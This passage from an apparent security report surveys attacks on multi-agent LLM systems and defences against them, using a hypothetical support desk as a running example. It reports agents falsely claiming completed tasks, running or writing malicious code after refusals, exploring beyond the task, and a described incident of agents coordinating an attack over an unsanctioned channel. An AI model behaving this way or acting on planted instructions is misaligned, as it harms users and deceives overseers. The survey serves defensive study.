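Some evidence suggests that dividing work among agents stops attacks. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, tried two published attacks, one of which uses deceptive pop-up windows, on single agents and on three multi-agent systems (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL). The attacks succeeded in 36.7 to 76.7 per cent of trials on the single agents, depending on the attack and the model. Neither attack succeeded on any of the multi-agent systems, whichever model was used.

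The comparison is not quite fair, because an attack's success meant different things for the two kinds of system. A single agent failed if it clicked on a malicious pop-up or gave a wrong answer, whereas a multi-agent system failed only if it carried out a harmful action such as deleting a file. In the one case that Liang and colleagues describe in detail, the pop-up got its instruction into LangManus's browser agent, but the instruction didn't reach the agent that could delete files. The zeros show that an attack written for one agent tends to fail at the first handover between agents.

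The researchers then adapted the attack to the graph. They worked out which agents the system contained and how they were connected, then planted text that each agent along a route was likely to treat as normal work and pass on. The target was an internal agent that could access files and run commands but had no contact with the outside world. It carried out the planted instruction in 40 to 78 per cent of runs, a range that covers the same three systems, five graphs and three models from 2024 and 2025, with 50 runs per configuration.

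Most of the attack's success came from knowing the graph. When the researchers removed that knowledge and spread the planted text in all directions, harmful commands succeeded in at most 8 per cent of runs in nearly every configuration reported.

They also attacked two existing applications, GPT Researcher and the financial system TradingAgents, and reached their goal in 17 of 20 scenarios. They could revise the text up to ten times per scenario and needed four rounds on average, so 17 of 20 is not a success rate per attempt.

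Two of the three failures occurred because the planted content was saved to a file that no agent read again. In the third, the channel carried mostly numbers, which the application arranged in a table, leaving little room for an instruction. This suggests that restricting the message format protects better than adding an agent.

The choice of graph had a moderate effect. Averaged over systems and models, harmful commands succeeded in about 61 per cent of runs in the star, 57 in the tree, 53 in the ring, 49 in the chain and 48 in the mesh, where agents have several routes to one another. This ranking differs from MAMA's, in which the tree was one of the safest designs and the densest graph was the least safe.

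The two studies measured different harms, which probably explains most of the difference in their results. A secret leaks if any route delivers it, so more routes are worse, whereas an attacker's instruction has to reach one particular agent in usable form. Liang and colleagues suggest that a coordinator relays the instruction with little loss, while many exchanges between equal agents tend to reword or filter it. Their mesh was also not fully connected, since its shortest attack route passed through two intermediate agents. A company that picks a star layout to keep outer agents away from each other's data should therefore expect the coordinator to relay an attacker's instructions efficiently.

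Dividing a system among several agents makes it harder to attack, because attack text written for a single agent often fails. But it doesn't create a security boundary as long as the agents can send each other free text.

### Finding and cutting off infected agents

Software could limit harm that spreads through messages by monitoring them and disconnecting agents that seem compromised. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a graph neural network, a model that classifies each node using both its own data and that of its neighbours. After every round of discussion, it turns the agents' messages into embeddings, estimates which agents an attacker controls, and removes their outgoing edges for the next round, so that they can still receive messages but cannot send any.

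The results vary a great deal. In a star of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions, 24.7 per cent of agents gave wrong or malicious answers before any discussion. After three rounds, the share was 74.4 per cent without the defence and 29.1 per cent with it, so pruning prevented nearly all of the spread. But with Claude 3.5 Haiku under attacks through tools, the defence increased the share of misbehaving agents in all four types of graph, for example from 20.8 to 29.2 per cent in the chain.

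G-Safeguard, which was trained on eight agents, also worked on much larger groups. With 65 agents, it cut the share of compromised agents after three rounds from 50.8 to 11.5 per cent, and with 80 agents from 22.8 to 2.2 per cent.

Disconnecting the original attacker does not help with the agents it has already convinced. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats these infected agents as a separate class. Its detector also checks the neighbours of any agent that appears infected, because the infection must have come from one of them. If they all appear healthy, the detector has either raised a false alarm or missed an attacker or infected agent nearby. The defence replaces attackers with copies of a healthy agent and uses a language model to clean up infected agents' replies. The table shows the percentage of agents misbehaving after three rounds in the paper's comparison on randomly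 generated graphs of GPT-4o mini agents.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, common-sense questions | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| False answers, general knowledge | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| False answers, school mathematics | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Attack through tools | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |

INFA-Guard's advantage is largest against tool and memory attacks. But against tool attacks on Qwen3-235B, a rival, AgentSafe, left only 0.3 per cent of agents misbehaving, compared with 3.7 per cent for INFA-Guard, although Zhou and colleagues say that INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in all scenarios with both models they tested. In larger groups, INFA-Guard cut the rate from 20.9 to 9.1 per cent with 20 agents and from 17.3 to 9.2 per cent with 50.

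Neither repair suits the support desk well. Both teams mostly tested groups of agents that discuss the same question, where the others can carry on without one member. If the company's detector cuts off the intake agent, no email gets answered. INFA-Guard replaces an agent with a copy of a healthy one, including its role, memory, tools and model. A copy of the ticket agent can't do the records agent's work, and a copy of the records agent placed elsewhere would put customer data where the company didn't want it.

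Both detectors also need to see messages before they can classify an agent. Wang and colleagues state that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. Zhou and colleagues state that INFA-Guard needs at least one round of dialogue, as well as labelled training examples. The delay in detection is acceptable when agents are still debating an answer and can change it. It is much worse for secrets, most of which leaked in MAMA's first few rounds, and for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email.

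Liang and colleagues propose their own defence, T-Guard, which starts earlier. It compares what an outward-facing agent saw with what the agent wrote, lowers the agent's trust score if the two don't match, and blocks risky actions by agents with low scores. The reported block rate of 94.8 per cent counts every attack that failed while T-Guard was running, but about half had failed without it. The average attack success rate fell from about 48 to 5 per cent, so T-Guard stopped roughly nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That is still a strong result, but Liang and colleagues tested a prototype on one system with one model, against an attack they had designed themselves.

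### Does hiding the graph help?

Keeping the graph secret is hard, though it seems an obvious precaution because the adapted attack relied on knowing the graph. Liang and colleagues reconstructed graphs using only questions sent through the public interface and the system's final answers, which is the same kind of access a customer has when emailing the support desk and reading the replies. Their average F1 score was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. F1 combines the share of real agents and links that the attacker found with the share of claimed ones that were real.

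The company could filter agents' names out of messages, which defeats an earlier method of asking agents who their neighbours are. *Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that filtering isn't enough when an attacker controls one agent in the group, because the attacker can identify agents by how they write. A classifier trained on sample conversations recognised the sender of a message with an F1 of 0.88 to 0.98, and the researchers' methods then recovered the whole graph with an F1 of 0.79 to 1.00. The attacker has to know which agents take part and needs sample conversations to train on. That is plausible when several organisations run a joint system, the case the researchers consider, but less so for an outsider writing to a support desk. They tested the attack only in the laboratory.

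Misleading observers protects the communication graph better than silence does. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds fake edges to the graph and has agents send believable messages along them. This reduced the F1 of the best reconstruction method from over 0.87 to 0.62, and the overall similarity between the reconstructed and the real graph from over 0.94 to 0.71, while largely preserving the system's answers. A rival defence, MIRAGE, shows observers a rewritten version of the conversation, but Cheung and colleagues object that it fails if the original messages leak by another route.

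With an F1 of 0.62, an attacker can still recover a good part of the graph, and the measurements do not show whether that is enough to guide an attack. The defence also assumes that the attacker already has the messages between agents. At a support desk, those messages would contain customers' data, so the attacker would have that data before inferring any of the graph.

Fake edges can themselves leak secrets. The sender writes each fake message using its real output, so the message can carry real data even though the workflow doesn't need it. If the company adds a fake edge from the records agent to the ticket agent, it shortens the route between a secret and an agent that shouldn't have it. Cheung and colleagues define a fake edge as harmless if the system's answers and accuracy stay the same, so an edge can meet their definition and still expose a customer's address.

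## Delegation and unplanned channels between agents

Agents can send each other requests for action as well as claims and secrets. When the intake agent reads a customer's email and asks the billing agent for a refund, the billing agent does something the intake agent has no right to do. The company wants this, because it divided the support desk so that the agent reading strangers' email couldn't move money. But anyone who can steer the intake agent may be able to move money through the billing agent. How much they can move depends on whose rights the system applies to the request.

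### Three rules for a refund

Let B be the set of actions that the billing agent may take, and U the set open to the user for whom the work began. The system can let the billing agent use all of B, all of U, or only the actions that belong to both sets:

E = B ∩ U

Suppose the billing agent may refund any customer's order up to €500. A signed-in customer may claim a refund of any amount on her own recent orders, and a support employee may refund any order up to €2,000. The table shows how the billing agent handles five requests from the intake agent. In the last two, the user is an employee who has asked the agents to process her email queue, and one of the emails contains a planted instruction.

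| Request | Billing agent's own rights | The user's rights | Only rights that both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer wants €80 for her own order | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Customer wants €80 for a stranger's order | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Customer wants €900 for her own order | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Planted instruction to refund €400 | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Planted instruction to refund €1,500 | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

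If the billing agent uses its own rights, every customer can use those rights through it, and the agent becomes a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national agencies wrote together, lists privilege among its main risk categories. TechInformed reports that the guidance includes a confused deputy scenario and warns that over-privileged agents can increase the damage from a single compromise.

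Using the user's rights protects customers from one another but makes the billing agent as powerful as whoever is using it. Allowing only the rights that both hold is safer, since it never permits more than either of the other rules. However, it also blocks the legitimate €900 refund, which an employee then has to issue by hand.

All three rules allow the planted €400 refund. Both the employee and the billing agent may make such a refund, and none of the rules depends on who wrote the email.

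The company has to leave the rights of the sender, the intake agent, out of the calculation. The intake agent has no right to issue refunds, so if its rights also counted, no refund would belong to all three sets and the billing agent couldn't do its job. But leaving them out lets the intake agent trigger actions it could not take itself.

The rules that refer to U also need a verified user, which an ordinary email doesn't provide. The company must therefore either treat the sender as having no rights and have an employee approve each refund, or use the billing agent's own rights.

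### Who counts as the user

ServiceNow, whose platform many companies use for IT support tickets and other internal requests, offers versions of all three rules in its agent product, Now Assist. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that an agent runs by default as a "dynamic user", with the rights of whoever invoked it. An administrator can instead make it run as an "AI user", an account with fixed roles that may exceed the invoking user's. Role masking, which corresponds to the formula above, limits a dynamic user to those of the invoking user's roles that are also on an approved list, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*.

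In a chain of agents, however, the "invoking user" need not be the person who started the work. The platform checks each component against the identity of the component directly before it. If a workflow runs as an AI user and calls an agent with role masking, the agent receives the roles that its approved list shares with the AI user, regardless of the roles held by the employee who started the workflow. An employee who is allowed to start the workflow but not to issue refunds could therefore trigger a refund, even though the billing agent follows the most restrictive of the three rules. This is not a bug, since ServiceNow documents the behaviour and presents the AI user as a way to give elevated access, but someone reading only the billing agent's settings could easily miss it.

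Masks also accumulate along the chain. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that a role removed at the workflow level is unavailable to the agents and skills below it. The workflow's list must therefore include every role that any later agent will need. When an automatic trigger starts an agent, as an incoming email does at the support desk, ServiceNow's platform runs the agent in a system session that isn't tied to an individual user.

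### Agents that recruit other agents

In 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that someone with very few rights on ServiceNow's platform could get its agents to fetch a confidential ticket. He deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's, and had that user submit a ticket containing a planted instruction.

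The attack began when the administrator asked for work on that ticket. The categorising agent couldn't carry out the instruction with its own tools, so the platform brought in the agent that managed records. This agent opened a ticket that the low-privileged user wasn't allowed to see and copied its contents into the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the company.

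The low-privileged user never invoked an agent. Both agents ran with the administrator's rights because the administrator had started the interaction, so every access check passed. This is the same kind of attack as the planted €400 refund, but it involves a ticket instead of money.

Three default settings connected the two agents. The language model has to support agent discovery, and both models that customers could choose at the time did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and the platform automatically groups agents deployed to the same channel into a team. Each agent also has to be "discoverable", and the platform marks agents that way when someone publishes them. An orchestrator then searches the team for an agent suited to the task. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* defines "discoverable" as allowing the platform to invoke an agent when it matches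 what a user says. That definition doesn't mention other agents, so an administrator could well leave the setting on without realising that it also opens communication paths between agents.

The tools must also be able to act without approval, and AppOmni recommends supervised mode, in which a person confirms each sensitive action. A system property can override that mode so that supervised tools run without confirmation. According to both AppOmni and ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference*, this override is off by default.

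ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that it was expected under certain defaults, but called the discovery "alarming" in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025). The two positions are compatible, because administrators can change all the settings involved and nobody broke an access rule, but the defaults connected agents whose owners had not decided to connect them. That is a poor choice for a product that reads text from users with few access rights. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding, as it announced a product for monitoring Now Assist agents that November (AppOmni, 2025). The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products from MIT, classes the finding as risk research rather than an incident. It is also separate from a vulnerability in Now Assist that, according to CyberScoop, ServiceNow patched without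 finding evidence of earlier exploitation.

ServiceNow has since tightened the controls, though its pages don't link the changes to AppOmni's report. Chen lists two settings that builders must now complete. One controls who may discover and use an agent, and the other, required since the December 2025 release, controls role masking. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* adds that masking works only when a system property is on. Otherwise, agents inherit every role of the user who invokes them, which ServiceNow says may increase the risk of privilege escalation and accidental data exposure.

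Role masking would probably have stopped the records agent from making someone an administrator, if its approved list left out the roles needed for that. It would probably not have stopped the agent from copying the ticket, because reading one ticket and updating another is its normal work. AppOmni's advice to divide agents into small teams by task addresses this better. If the categorising agent can't reach any agent that writes to records, it can't pass the instruction on to one, but the company also loses any useful work the two agents could do together.

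### When one agent reads and another runs code

An attacker can exploit the orchestrator's reliance on reports from the other agents in a multi-agent system. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish the content that agents pass on from metadata such as error messages and progress reports, which the orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. In their attack, a web page or file contains text that imitates metadata. The agent that reads it passes the text on, and the orchestrator treats it as a trusted report from that agent. The orchestrator then directs an agent that can execute code to run the attacker's code.

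The researchers tested three frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with four models from 2024. AutoGen offered three ways of coordinating agents, making five arrangements in all. A malicious web page led to code execution in 45 to 64 per cent of runs on average, depending on the arrangement. This range is approximate, because averaging the rates for individual models sometimes gives a higher figure, such as about 77 per cent for AutoGen's fixed speaking order. Older prompt injection texts worked in no more than 1 per cent of runs, which agrees with Liang and colleagues' finding that attacks written for a single agent tend to fail when one agent hands over to another.

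The results for GPT-4o show that a model's refusal of direct requests can do little to protect such a system. The systems using GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user directly asked for it, but they ran it in 58 to 90 per cent of cases when the request arrived through a web page. Attempts to steal personal data from a CrewAI system succeeded less often, probably because they took more steps. They worked in 3 to 27 per cent of runs through a web page and 23 to 65 per cent through a local file.

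In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote it instead, with a comment warning against running it, and another agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in the text, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. These agents had been told to complete a task, and the orchestrator treated a refusal as another obstacle. One agent's refusal stops the system only if ordinary program code then ends the task.

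The success rates are out of date, since the models are about two years old and the frameworks have changed. How a claim gets separated from its source depends less on the particular model. At the support desk, a customer could write that the accounts department has already approved her refund. If the intake agent summarises this as "refund approved by accounts", the billing agent receives what looks like an internal decision, with nothing to show that it came from the customer.

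### Two weeks with live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six OpenClaw agents that ran continuously and dealt with many people. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, a virtual machine, a memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, where the agents could also talk to each other. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, and the paper describes eleven representative cases.

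Several of these were failures of delegation. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive actions on their machines. In one case, someone posed as an agent's owner. The agents acted on requests with their own rights rather than the requester's, and those rights included unrestricted access to the command line, so a stranger whose request an agent followed could use everything the owner had given it.

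Shapira and colleagues also report that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and another case concerned agents passing on libellous claims within their community. Communication between agents could also help. In one failed attempt to get at agents' configuration files, agents coordinated with each other over the suspicious request.

Some agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A person can check such a report, but an orchestrator often has no other information. If a billing agent wrongly reports that it has cancelled a payment, the reply agent could confirm the cancellation to the customer.

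The study can't be used to estimate how often this happens in companies, because the researchers were looking for failures, and one example is enough to prove a vulnerability exists. They also gave the agents more freedom than a careful company would, including the ability to rewrite their own operating instructions. But the agents seldom acted on their own initiative, and people started most of their actions. The spread between agents therefore required them to read each other's messages, but not to be highly autonomous.

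### What a verified sender proves

A protocol between agents can let the billing agent verify that a refund request came from the intake agent, for instance with a token or a digital signature. A signature also reveals whether the message was changed on the way. Both checks still pass when a planted email has led the real intake agent to send the request.

Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. Authentication establishes whether the name on a message is genuine, but a genuine sender may still have no good reason for its request. The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the US standards institute NIST announced in February 2026, lists identity and authorisation as separate priorities, along with security.

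The billing agent could require evidence from earlier in the chain. If the customer signs in and confirms "refund €80 for order 5212", the intake agent can forward that confirmation with its request, in a form that the billing system can verify. A planted instruction in a forwarded email could not produce this confirmation. The billing system still has to check its own records to see whether the order qualifies under the company's refund policy, because the confirmation shows only that the customer wants the refund.

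### Channels missing from the diagram

A protocol can check only the messages that pass through it. Two agents are also connected if one can write to a place the other reads, even if the design shows no link between them. For example, the ticket agent records faults in the ticket system. If the intake agent searches that system for known faults, text from one customer's email can pass through a ticket and into the handling of another customer's email. The search also creates a loop through which errors can return, although the pipeline looks one-way on the diagram.

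| Shared resource | How it connects agents | What can cross |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | One agent records a fault, and another looks for similar faults | Planted instructions and private details from the original email |
| Files | Agents save attachments and drafts in the same folder | A contract or a harmful document that another agent later opens |
| Cache | One agent's lookup leaves a result that another agent receives | A record that the second agent has no right to request |
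| Logs | All agents write to them, and one reads them to investigate errors | Customer data and text from strangers inside error messages |
| Common account | Two agents sign in as the same user | Everything the account can open, including the other agent's work |

If all five support agents can read and write to the same log, each can pass text to the other four. That makes 5 × 4 = 20 directed edges, as many as in the fully connected graph, even if the official design is a chain.

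Some products create these connections by default. ServiceNow's October 2025 reference lists two memory settings that are on by default. One keeps short-term memory from one run to the next within a conversation, normally as a summary. The other stores memories of past interactions for later ones. With either setting on, an agent can receive text from an earlier run without anyone sending it a message.

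An unplanned channel can cause harm even when nobody exploits it. In one test by Triedman and colleagues, a user asked a system to describe a harmless file. After finishing, the system explored the directory on its own, found a malicious file stored there for other tests, and ran it.

A far larger unplanned channel appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to UNDEF's Spanish-language summary, *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

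A company can find many such channels by listing where each agent can write and read, then looking for places where one agent can write and another can read. The list should be based on the agents' actual permissions, because two agents that share an account can open the same folders whether or not their instructions mention them. Giving agents separate accounts and folders removes some of the channels. The ticket system will remain a channel because the engineers need it, so the company has to treat any ticket containing a customer's words as if the customer had sent it directly to every agent that can read it.

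## Designs that keep untrusted content away from sensitive actions

Text from a customer is no more trustworthy after it has passed through a ticket or several agents. The company can rely on the model to treat such text with caution, helped by instructions, training or a filter that looks for suspicious text. Or it can use ordinary program code to track where each piece of text came from and block certain actions once the agent has read untrusted text. A planted instruction may still change the model's behavior, but the code limits which actions the agent can then take.

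### Asking the model to resist

Defences that rely on a model's judgement often do well in the tests published with them, but those tests tend to use a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers from a model). Automated methods and human attackers revised their text based on how each defended system responded. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for most of them.

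The defences included special prompts, extra training, separate detectors and hidden test signals. Two of the prompting methods let through as little as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Attacks adapted to these defences got past both more than 95 per cent of the time. Detectors missed many attacks that looked like ordinary office rules, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of harmless mail.

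These attackers had advantages that a stranger writing to a support desk would lack, such as large computing budgets and, when attacking detectors, a confidence score after each attempt. The 90 per cent figure therefore does not predict results in a real deployment, but it shows that a good score against fixed attacks proves little. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

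Later models resist attacks better, but repeated attempts still often succeed. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, under adaptive attack in programming tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63.0 per cent after a hundred. Some tasks are probably much harder to attack than others, because if each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, an attacker would succeed within a hundred attempts 99 per cent of the time. Narisetty and colleagues therefore overstate the trend when they describe it as a climb towards certainty. But 63 per cent is still far too high for a support desk that anyone can email a hundred times. The memory tests on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 suggest that adaptive attacks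 still work against 2026 models.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control, a technique decades older than language models, puts the limits in program code. The host attaches a label to every value the agent handles. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), each label records whether the value is trusted and who may read it.

When the agent combines two values, x and y, the result takes the stricter of each part:

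trust(x, y) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The host gives a model's output the combined label of everything in the model's context window, because it can't determine which parts influenced the output. For example, if only Ann and Ben may read one document and only Ben and Carla may read another, then only Ben may read a summary of both.

Before a tool runs, the host checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

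- A consequential call, such as a refund, may run only if the decision to make it and its arguments come from trusted text.
- A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

A company can apply either rule or both. Since ordinary code does the checking, a persuasive email can't talk it into an exception.

### One email through the labels

Suppose customer A has signed in and writes that an invoice looks wrong and the software shows an error message. The support agent looks up the invoice, drafts a reply and prepares a ticket for the engineers.

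| Text | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's standing instructions | Trusted | Anyone |
| A's email | Untrusted | A and support staff |
| A's invoice, fetched after the agent read the email | Untrusted | A and support staff |
| The reply to A | Untrusted | A and support staff |
| The ticket about the error | Untrusted | A and support staff |

The company wrote the invoice, but a model that had read the email chose which invoice to fetch, so the result is also untrusted.

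If the host applies only the rule about recipients, it allows the reply, because A may read everything in it, but blocks the ticket, because engineers are not among the email's permitted readers. Opening tickets is part of the agent's job, and the error message is harmless, but the label covers the whole email, including A's home address. Adding all engineers to the list of readers would let through both the ticket and the address. The company could instead have an employee approve the ticket, or have the agent pass on only an error code from a fixed list.

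If the email contains a planted instruction to fetch customer B's contract, the policy may allow the lookup, since reading a record changes nothing. Only B and support staff may read the contract, so the combined label leaves support staff as the only permitted readers. The host then blocks any reply to A, even a harmless one, until the agent starts again with a fresh context window that doesn't contain B's contract.

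The rule about recipients limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent it. If A forwards an error report that someone else wrote, an instruction in the report could still make the agent send A false payment details. The rule about trusted decisions would stop this, but it would also stop every other automatic reply, because every case at the support desk begins with an untrusted email.

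Labels also don't prevent people from inferring secrets from the agent's behaviour. If the agent opened a certain type of ticket only for customers with overdue bills, an engineer could learn who was behind on payments without seeing an invoice. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean forbidding the agent to do anything publicly visible after it had read something secret. The initial labels also have to be correct, and Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of Costa's system treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

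### CaMeL: a plan that the email can't change

In the basic agent loop, a single email makes the whole context window untrusted. Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM (large language model) pattern in 2023 to avoid this. One model plans the work and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. Ordinary code fills in the values when the tool runs.

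In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the planning model turns a trusted request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) explains that retrieved data cannot change the program's control flow, and that "capabilities" attached to values restrict where those values can go. These capabilities are tags that record a value's origin and permitted readers, whereas Hardy's capabilities authorise access to a file.

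At the support desk, the program could have five steps:

1. Read the email into a variable.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the invoice number.
3. Fetch that invoice for the signed-in customer.
4. Have the quarantined model draft a reply.
5. Send the reply to the same customer.

A planted instruction can't add a sixth step, but it can change the invoice number or the wording of the reply. The records server and the tags therefore still have to stop the wrong data from reaching the customer.

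The guarantee assumes that the request is trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists the user, the planning model and the tools' code as trusted parts of such systems. That suits a person instructing their own assistant, but a support desk receives its requests from strangers, so the company would have to write the trusted request itself and use it for every email. This works for routine questions about invoices, but less well when the right next step depends on what the customer wrote. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan can't depend on results that arrive while it runs.

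Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. None of the injection attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. A loss of seven percentage points is small for that level of protection. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. To adopt it, a company would have to rebuild its agent around the interpreter.

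CaMeL's designers also showed that information can leak indirectly through side channels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as exceptions and dynamic typing make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. But CaMeL works with an unmodified model, so the company can switch models without losing the protection.

### FIDES: looking at data when the task requires it

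FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model read untrusted data but then restricts what it can do. The host hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing it would make the context less trusted. The model can pass the variable on unread, have an isolated model process it, or read it directly. If it reads the variable, the policy will refuse certain calls afterward.

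The isolated model can be limited to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a list. The label records this format, and a policy may allow the agent to act on a yes-or-no answer even if it comes from untrusted text, because the answer carries only one bit. At the support desk, an isolated model could classify each email as a billing question, a fault report or something else, and the planning model could use that to choose the next step. An attacker could get an email misclassified but couldn't pass an instruction through the answer.

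Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using attacks written with knowledge of the agent's tools. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the same checks, none succeeded against either, so the policy provided the protection. FIDES's contribution was to let the agent complete more tasks under that policy. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

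| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The simple averages are 84, 42 and 50 per cent. FIDES therefore recovered only part of the loss caused by the checks, and in travel it did worse than the basic agent because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

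Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest. Their most favourable figure is a drop of 6.3 per cent with o1, a stronger model, but they measured it with the policy checks switched off. Both models are from 2024, and current ones should lose less usefulness through mistakes with variables. A better model can't remove the loss caused by the policy itself. In banking, for example, the host lets the agent read a file but then blocks the payment requested in it.

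How much work such refusals block depends on the job. The next step depended on tool results in 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44 per cent of its banking tasks. A support desk is probably more like banking. The tested version of FIDES also lacked enforced answer formats, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so there is no measurement of the feature a support desk would need most.

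### Fewer questions for people

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to designs with labels. They score a protected agent as if no person were available and an unprotected one as if a person would approve every action. Their alternative measure is

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k human interventions) / (all tasks)

When k is 0, the measure counts only tasks that the agent finishes within the policy and without help. Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. It gives the planning model information about the labels and the policy so that the model can look for a route the policy allows. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut interventions by a factor of up to 1.9.

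Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. In one of the paper's examples, an email lists ten jobs. An agent that simply read the email would need ten approvals, but if a person endorses the email first, that one approval covers all ten jobs. A person still has to approve each call that releases secrets, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

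Endorsement saves time but makes security depend more on one decision. If the person overlooks a planted line in the email, the host will treat all later calls as trusted. The measure can't show this danger, because it counts only harmless runs and assumes the person would approve.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. It recommends limiting what agents can do, so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six patterns that follow this principle to varying degrees, shown here as the support desk might use them.

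| Pattern | Use at the support desk | What a planted instruction can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a fixed reply or link and never sees the result | Make it pick the wrong one |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads any tool results | Change the content of a reply or ticket |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each attachment and answers only whether it is an invoice | Get its own attachment misfiled |
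| Dual LLM | The planning model handles the email only as a variable | Distort the text in the variable |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, and ordinary code runs it | Distort the values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The host deletes the customer's request once the model has turned it into a database query | Influence the query |

CaMeL is an example of the fifth pattern. "Plan then execute" protects the desk only if the model plans before it sees the email. If the email counts as the user's request, an instruction planted in it can shape the plan.

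For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. The chatbot could, for instance, answer a question about an invoice with a link to a page where the customer signs in to see it. The chatbot would never handle invoices, so it couldn't send one to the wrong person. But it couldn't explain why the amount had changed, which the customer probably wanted to know.

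The paper supports the patterns with ten case studies and argues for them based on how the systems work. That is reasonable, because an attacker's text, however good, can't make the agent use a tool it can't call. The argument fails if the builder overlooks a consequential action, such as displaying an image that sends data out, as in ForcedLeak.

### Do the outer limits survive an adaptive attacker?

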